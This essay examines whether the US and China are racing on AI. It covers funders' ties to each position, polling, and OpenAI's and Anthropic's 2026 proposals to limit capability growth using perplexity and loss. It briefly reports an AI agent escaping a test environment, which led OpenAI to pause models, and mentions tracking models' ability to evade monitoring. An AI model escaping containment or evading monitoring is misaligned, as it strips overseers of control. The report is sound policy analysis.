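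Official language has also begun to change. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay makes it hard to argue that Beijing sees AI only as a technology like electricity. But a warning about an intelligence explosion is not obviously a call to pursue one, and the essay may help people who want an agreement more than people who want a race.

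### A contest over use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries overtake their rivals more by spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy than by inventing it first. Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society who worked in China for about twenty years, applies similar reasoning to AI in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He says a lab leads a benchmark for only a week or two, and may have spent ten times as much as the lab that catches it. He puts American spending at over $1 trillion a year and Chinese spending at $50 to $80 billion, for models that score within two or three per cent of each other.

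Graylin's best evidence is that China turned down Nvidia's H200, which he says is about twice as good as Huawei's chip. A country desperate to reach AGI first would buy any chip that made it faster, but Beijing preferred to protect its own chip makers. That suggests China isn't rushing to reach AGI first, though a government that expected a long race, or expected Washington to cut off supplies again, might have made the same choice.

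Graylin is less convincing on regulation. He calls the claim that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS", because Chinese regulators have checked 700 or 800 models before release and can hold labs liable for harm. But much of that checking concerns data, labelling and political messages, and he says himself that it hasn't slowed Chinese labs much. It shows that Beijing will regulate AI, but not whether it would stop a lab from building a more capable model.

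Chhabra also counts adoption as one of his three contests, so he and Graylin disagree mainly about whether a lead in models grows by itself. Graylin doubts that it does, because even a very intelligent system needs experiments and data to learn anything new about the world, and those take time. The labs now take self-improvement more seriously than he does. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals.

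### The case for agreed limits

Some people accept that a race is under way, or soon could be, and want to stop it. Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, wrote in a working paper that there were two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement (Ferguson (2026)). Rendall and colleagues doubt that China has started racing, but think American talk of a race could make it start. They see three dangers:

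- The United States might lose.
- Fear of falling behind could lead to war, especially if governments hand military decisions to AI, or if one of them thinks its rival is about to gain a permanent advantage.
- Both countries could cut corners on safety and lose control of the AI itself.

The usual answer is that a lead allows time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country comfortably ahead could use part of its lead to make AI safe, then offer its rivals a deal. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not respond and that Washington would actually use the lead for safety. The second assumption is weaker, because a president who thinks the country is winning has little reason to slow down, and even less if he or she thinks it is losing.

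### Who holds these views?

| Position | Who has argued it | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| The US needs a lead | Chhabra, Amodei | Anthropic; Chhabra also worked at CSET and the NSC |
| The US needs a lead | Sacks, Krishnan | Venture capital; Trump's White House |
| The race is largely a Western construction | Ó hÉigeartaigh | A co-author edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving |
| The contest is over use | Graylin | Asia Society, Stanford; the Council on Foreign Relations gave him a platform |
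| The contest is over use | Ding | Once worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded |
| Rivals should agree on limits | Altman, Greg Brockman | OpenAI, which received $30 million from Coefficient Giving in 2017 |
| Rivals should agree on limits | Rendall and colleagues | None identified |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has or had a link to all four positions. Transformer's article names Coefficient Giving as part of the group that shaped Biden's thinking about the race, and discloses that it funds Transformer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Coefficient Giving pays for one view on China.

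Coefficient has links to every position but doesn't support them all equally. CSET alone received $97 million, and a newsletter costs far less to run than a think tank with dozens of analysts. Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the funder's critics, works on catastrophic AI risk, as do many of its grantees. Graylin, who thinks the "Terminator" scenario is one of the less likely dangers, appears to have gained attention without the funder's help.

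Two of the best-connected promoters of the race have also put their names to one of the main arguments against racing at full speed. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". The same year, he and Eric Schmidt, the CSET donor, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. *Superintelligence Strategy* warned that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, and compared the result to "global Russian roulette". Wang and Schmidt still wanted the United States to compete.

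### The labs' proposals of late 2026

OpenAI went further on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

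They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text before it gets any further training. If p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next, perplexity = exp(−average of ln p). Lower scores are better, and a score of 4 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers also use the exponent, −average of ln p, which they call the "loss".

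OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own figures a few days earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that publishing them would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered for the company on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures too and said he was eager to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, describes these drawbacks.

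Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in its second stage of training, when it practises solving problems and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Labs could also raise a model's loss on purpose without making it less capable. And a limit on the first stage would push labs to do more of the second, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. He would also track a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

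The insiders widened the debate only by giving an existing position more influential supporters. Outsiders had been arguing for limits for years, and in 2023 thousands of people signed a public letter asking labs to pause. In 2026 insiders began asking for limits too, and a senator can ignore a philosopher who wants to slow down AI much more easily than the chief executive of OpenAI.

The ties between the labs may even have helped. Their leaders know one another, several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the two companies took under two weeks to exchange data that labs rarely share.

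The insiders' version is also weaker than what many outsiders wanted. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Brockman also helped found Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes policies it thinks would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". One person can sincerely support both limits and the super PAC's aims, but candidates who take its money will probably hear more about China than about limits.

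The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, includes some of what OpenAI left out. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

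### Do limits need China's agreement?

None of these proposals formally requires Beijing's agreement. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that labs could adopt individually, each promising not to cross a shared limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Congress can regulate companies in the United States without another country's consent. The practical difficulty is that a careful country could fall behind, just as a careful lab could. OpenAI says that shared rules are necessary to keep careful labs from falling behind, and that pausing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, had a "real competitive cost".

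How much it applies depends on the size of the lead. If Chinese labs are L months behind and keep up their pace while American labs slow to a fraction s of their current speed, the lead lasts L/(1 − s) months. If the lead is six months, as Lohn told Congress, American labs could stop completely for six months, work at half speed for a year, or work at 80 per cent of full speed for two and a half years before China caught up. Chinese labs learn a lot from American models, so they would probably slow down too, which could make these periods longer.

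A modest slowdown could start without China, but a long pause probably couldn't. This is why Anthropic can support both chip controls and limits on AI development, since a bigger US lead would leave more time for a slowdown. Officials in Beijing would see a rival trying to hold them back while it decides how fast to go. OpenAI's September call for international standards has a section headed "The United States should lead", which is unlikely to ease that concern.

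The US has held some talks with China. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump said after his Beijing summit in May 2026 that he and Xi had discussed cooperation on AI. Transformer cites a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering formal talks under Bessent, who had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

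### What the public thinks

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent said too slowly.

Washington's priorities have been very different. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cite a report that in September he played down calls for a slowdown. Biden's senior staff had a similar focus. Axios reporters who talked to them in January 2025 wrote that every background conversation "came back to China".

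Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want China to be behind, so the poll doesn't show that the public rejects racing. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 60 per cent supported the Chip Security Act. Together, the two results look more like a wish to keep chips from China and slow down at home than opposition to the race. Anthropic's stated position is similar. No one in either poll had to choose between a slower American AI industry and a Chinese lead, which is the choice politicians think they face.

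### Applying the four tests

Every position on racing China still appeared in print. Paul Triolo warned in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the American approach could lead to conflict and wreck progress towards a global safety framework. In June 2026 a Cambridge project published Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology of arguments against the arms-race idea. The project's director, Verity Harding, was DeepMind's first global head of policy. The contributors argued that the idea could narrow political choices and become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

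The range of views was much narrower inside government. No senior official under either president seems to have argued that there was no race or that the United States didn't need to lead. The range in Congress was similarly narrow. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the assumptions that senators and witnesses shared in the 2023 and 2024 hearings. The paper uses the term for the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests.

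It is harder to judge whether sceptics of the race had access to officials. Kyle Chan of Brookings, who told Transformer that Chinese developers are racing for efficiency and adoption instead, testified to the House China committee in April 2026, so that view did reach Congress. There is no public record of officials turning sceptics away. But sceptics can be attacked for their views. When Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. A junior staffer who saw that would hesitate to suggest cooperation in a memo.

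People's views on racing China matched their institutional ties only loosely. Cuéllar wrote with a Carnegie colleague that the winner of the US-China AI race was AI itself, and Anthropic still hired him to run its global policy. The choice wasn't strange, since Anthropic worries about AI risk as well as China, but it shows that the company doesn't hire only people who believe in the race.

The change of president in 2025 is the best evidence that the old network wasn't sustaining the idea of a race. Nearly all the people responsible for AI policy left, and their successors came from different institutions and reversed some of their chip rules. The new officials changed what winning the race meant, but they still aimed to win it. The labs' proposals in 2026 also support this, because Altman and Brockman moved towards limits while staying in the same jobs, after one of their own agents had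 escaped.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on export controls. No president signed an order to race, so there are no drafts to compare and no officials who remember losing the argument. The Clark Center asked economists about chips, but nobody appears to have asked a similar panel whether China is racing or whether the United States should. The shared network may have made the assumption of a race feel more natural to the people in it. But politicians who had never heard of CSET made the same assumption, and rivalry with a powerful country explains that more simply than anyone's grants or former employers do.
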